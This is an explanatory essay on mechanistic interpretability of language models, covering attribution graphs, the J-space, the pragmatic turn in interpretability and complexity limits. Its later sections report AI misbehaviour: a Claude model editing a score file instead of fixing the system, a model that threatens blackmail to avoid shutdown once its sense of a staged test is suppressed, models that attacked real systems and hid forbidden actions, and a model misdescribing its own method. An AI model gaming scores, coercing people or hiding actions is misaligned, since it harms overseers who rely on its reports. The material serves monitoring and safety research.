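*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a clear case in a task like the one about Mary and John. Early in training, a model with 160 million weights preferred the wrong, repeated name, with an average logit difference of −0.75. When the researchers patched the model's internal state at the second mention of that name, the model preferred the right one. By the end of training, the unpatched model strongly preferred the right name, with a difference of 3.79, and disrupting the same state made the model do worse. The early result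 alone would have misled someone about what the state does in the finished model.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by repeating the intervention throughout training. Rivière and Trott did so in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models tell apart the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Trott describes the results in *How a model got its weights*. Certain heads began to attend to the informative word just as the model learned to distinguish the meanings. Ablating them had no effect before that point, but afterwards it weakened the ability without removing it completely. Researchers could use the timing to choose which heads to test, but they needed the ablations for evidence that the model used them.

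Saphra accepts that some claims need no history, for example that a neuron is active when some property is present. A mechanism can also work in the usual way without having been produced by training. Fittschen and colleagues also wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random network, using measurements of the English-trained model to design it but copying no weights from a trained one. After 30 million words of training, this network had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the network that started from the full English-trained model and 88.4 for one that started from random weights alone. No loss had shaped the hand-built circuit before that training began, so although its weights explained how it could copy, it was there because the researchers intended it to be.

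## How much of a large language model can be explained this way

Most of the circuits researchers have traced in detail are in small networks, or perform one narrow task in an old model such as GPT-2. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried the same approach on a model the company's customers were using. They could follow the main steps behind some answers, but for most prompts they learned little. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since shifted from trying to explain whole models toward narrower questions that matter for safety.

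### Building a more readable model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they chose because it was in commercial use. Its neurons seemed at the time to have too many unrelated roles to trace, so they built a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the blocks of units. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output instead of rebuilding the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later block. The transcoder they built had 30 million features.

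To trace the answer to one prompt, the researchers:

1. run the original model and record its activations and attention patterns;
2. run the replacement model with the same attention patterns, and add an "error node" wherever its activations differ from the original's;
3. calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer;
4. remove whatever contributes little, and group features with related meanings by hand;
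5. suppress or replace these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match.

The third step is easy once the attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors are fixed, because only multiplication and addition then connect one feature to the next:

contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (total weight from *s* to *t*).

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that favours the output "Austin", the Texas feature adds 3 to the other feature's total. An attribution graph shows these contributions between features. A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the method, which was developed on an 18-layer model.

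The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude until Lindsey and colleagues test it by intervening on Claude itself. Even then, some of the agreement is automatic, because when they change a feature, they fix the activations up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in Claude's output.

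### From Dallas to Austin

Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by recalling an answer memorised from a similar sentence. The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The second led directly from Dallas to the answer.

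Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to completions that weren't capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features while running the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

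These results are good evidence that Claude has a working two-step route, since an answer memorised for Dallas would not change to Sacramento. They don't show how much of the original answer came from each route. Some replacements also needed unusually strong activations, particularly those that swapped Texas for something other than a US state.

### How Claude adds, and how it describes adding

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph again had two routes, but here both were necessary. The first estimated the size of the sum. Its features responded to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and activated a feature for sums near 92. The second worked out the last digit, with a feature that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and that favoured answers ending in 5. Together, the two routes identify the answer as 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

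To label the features, Lindsey and colleagues recorded their activations for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In an academic citation, it was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so adding 36 gives the year of that volume, 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature for many tasks, so it isn't something the researchers read into one sum.

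When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it gave the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for the sum in this conversation contained the same features as before, which don't carry the 1. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training text, but learned whatever method of adding lowered the loss.

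The mismatch shows that a fluent account of a method is poor evidence that the model used it, even though a graph that omits much of the model can't rule out carrying. The two methods should also fail differently. Failing to carry makes the answer ten too low, whereas a bad estimate of the sum could make it ten too low or ten too high. An estimate of 101, for example, is closer to 105 than to the correct answer, 95.

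### What the graphs leave out

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean that they have explained a quarter of the model. They published the successes, and stress that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The error nodes have no interpretation, and grouping features by hand simplifies the graphs further.

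The biggest gap is attention. The method takes the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In one case, when asked for the opposite of "small" in French, Claude used features for the idea of an opposite. These led to features for "large" mainly by changing where certain heads attended, so the graph is missing this central step.

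It can also be hard to tell whether a result reflects a gap in the method or a fact about the model. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, features for the rhyme word were often active before the second line began. Adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of trials on 25 poems. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always choose the rhyme in advance, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

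### The J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a set of directions that many steps share, rather than tracing every step behind one answer.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer they calculated

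*J* = average of (change in final vector per small change in the vector at this layer).

The average covers a thousand prompts, every position in them, and the effects on the current and all later positions. Averaging matters because a direction may raise the probability of "spider" in one sentence by accident. Multiplying an activation vector by *J* and then applying the model's usual conversion to token probabilities gives a ranked list of words. If a word ranks high, the activation tends to make the model output it, now or later, across many contexts.

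Each token has its own direction. The J-space consists of the points formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The word "spider" appeared on the J-lens list in the middle layers, although it is not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, the same kind of swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

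The "ant" direction might have contained a little of the answer "6", in which case the exchange would not be evidence of a middle step. The researchers therefore also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the middle step took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

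They next asked whether the J-space matters more than other directions that carry the same information. They found a direction for each middle step by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it.

| What they exchanged | Matching answer, out of 90 prompts |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
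| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance but most of the effect. The experiment in the last row resembles those that held backup heads fixed in GPT-2. It shows that the part outside the J-space worked mostly by changing the J-space downstream.

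The J-space is also selective. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version of the test, performance on questions that required an intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements were almost unaffected.

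Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to a theory of the brain in which a small shared store makes information available to many specialised systems. As evidence, it reports that a single exchange of "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that Claude gave. In the full set of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words.

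*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports several close similarities. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory further, wrote it as an invited commentary after discussions with Anthropic that also led to new experiments. Gurnee and colleagues themselves list important differences, such as the absence of feedback loops within a single step of the model, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

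The J-space and attribution graphs have nearly opposite strengths for explaining computation. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the top entry in the J-lens list was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. This shows the order of the steps but not how the model adds 4 and 17. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 partly explained how a model adds two numbers. The J-space result is a mechanism sketch, because it identifies a shared place for intermediate results but not most of the parts that put them there and use them.

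The J-lens also misses ideas that no single token expresses, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version that gives less weight to noisy positions and finds intermediate steps more reliably. They asked readers to treat this result as preliminary.

### The case for explaining whole systems

Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires explanations of how a trained system works as a whole. They contrast this with the usual practice in explainable AI, which is to apply a separate method to each question. One method, LIME, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input to show which features mattered. Another identifies what change to a rejected loan application would have led to approval. Both can be useful, but neither is designed to predict what a system will do with an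 unfamiliar kind of input.

Kästner and Crook's main case study is the work on curves in InceptionV1, but they illustrate the danger with CLIP, which misclassified an apple as an iPod because of a paper label that read "iPod". They say that ordinary reliability tests could not have revealed this weakness in advance. A method like LIME could have highlighted the label after the mistake, but not explained why CLIP relied on it more than on the apple. Someone who knew about the neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name could have predicted the mistake. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine the same weakness in an airport weapons scanner. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations".

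The CLIP case is a good argument for looking inside a model, but a weaker one for explaining the whole model. A few neurons were enough to explain the mistake, and nobody has a full account of how CLIP works. Testing the model with a label also takes only a minute once someone thinks of it. Studying CLIP's neurons helped mainly by giving people a reason to try that test.

Large models have far too many weights to examine one by one, but Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur, as they did in the curve circuit, and that a useful explanation needn't go down to single weights. To the objection that new models appear faster than anyone can explain them, they reply that findings about one model may carry over to the next. This reply relies partly on Cao and Yamins's principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but the remaining solutions could still differ from one another. Kästner and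 Crook add that slow research could be an advantage if regulators required an explanation before deployment, because it would give policymakers time to catch up. The same argument would support any requirement that delayed deployment.

### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team had meanwhile become doubtful about complete explanations. In early 2025 it reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than features from sparse autoencoders. That December, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. They now choose problems that suit their skills and bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and they measure progress by experiment.

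In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommended proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for a safety goal. His example was work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, was more effective at influencing this than more complicated methods. A team that judged its work only by how convincing its explanations were might not have noticed that the simpler method worked better.

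Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme the same month. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms can separate hypotheses that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model that behaves well is scheming. He compared it to using a proper debugger instead of printing a program's values and guessing. He also thought the field was making progress. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and for several tasks they had found circuits simple enough to follow. But they hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

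The two sides disagree partly about what a score can show. A proxy task tests whether a method finds a problem that researchers already know about, because they need the right answers to calculate the score. Gao is concerned with problems that nobody has labelled. But if a method can't beat a simple probe on known problems, people have little reason to trust it on unknown ones.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models process information and generalise. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is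 much better at this than earlier Claude models, so the reasoning it does write may reveal less. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

Two of the best-equipped teams no longer expect full explanation soon enough to help with the problems they face, though neither announcement shows that it is impossible. Not everyone has followed them, since Goodfire published its study of neurons only a month before Anthropic's update.

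### What complexity theory rules out

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, too many to test them all to find the smallest one that produces a given answer. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search problem are NP-hard or worse for networks made of ordinary layers of units. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Many versions stay hard even when researchers limit features such as the size of the circuit, or accept an approximate answer.

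These results concern the worst case. The proofs typically construct a network whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, and training may never produce such a network. Training is also hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether even a network of three units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers still train much larger networks every day, because they only need good weights for the data they have.

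Some easier problems also remain useful. Suppose a researcher removes GPT-2's heads in a fixed order, and the answer is right with every head present and wrong with all of them removed. At some point, removing a single head must turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researcher can find such a head in about eight runs by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. The heads still present just before that removal give the right answer, and the set needs at least one of them to do so, although others may be idle. Adolfi and colleagues proved that circuits of this weaker kind are quick to find.

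The hardness results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Researchers who use approximations therefore have to test each circuit they find, and can't infer from the method alone that no smaller circuit would work. The results don't count against monitoring or steering, because neither requires finding the smallest circuit.

### What different uses require

An engineer steering a model needs a direction with the right effect and few side effects, and can measure both without knowing how the model uses the direction. Monitoring requires even less, because a signal only has to reliably accompany the problem. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that the scores measured. According to Anthropic, "manipulation" appeared on the J-lens list as the model typed the false values. An auditor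 could act on that without knowing which attention heads were involved.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach by training one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. AI agents with this tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, even if they are false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

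To explain why a model did something, an investigator has to show that the suspected cause made a difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, and "fake" and "fictional" were on the J-lens list before it replied. When researchers suppressed the directions for these words, and related directions, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on representing the situation as staged. This is a partial account of how the model's computation is organised, covering one internal cause and one effect, but it changes how people should interpret the test.

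Checking a model's description of its own method requires an account of the steps the model took, as the example of 36 + 59 showed. Predicting its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions often requires one too, unless those conditions resemble ones that people have already tested.

The most demanding use of a mechanistic explanation is to rule something out. To show that a model will never act on a hidden goal, an auditor would have to know every route by which such a goal could affect its output. Claude had two routes from Dallas to Austin, and someone who had found only the one through Texas might wrongly expect that blocking it would stop the model from answering. No current method finds every route in a large model. If "manipulation" appears on the J-lens list, an auditor has reason to investigate, but its absence is much weaker evidence because most of the model's activity lies outside the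 J-space.
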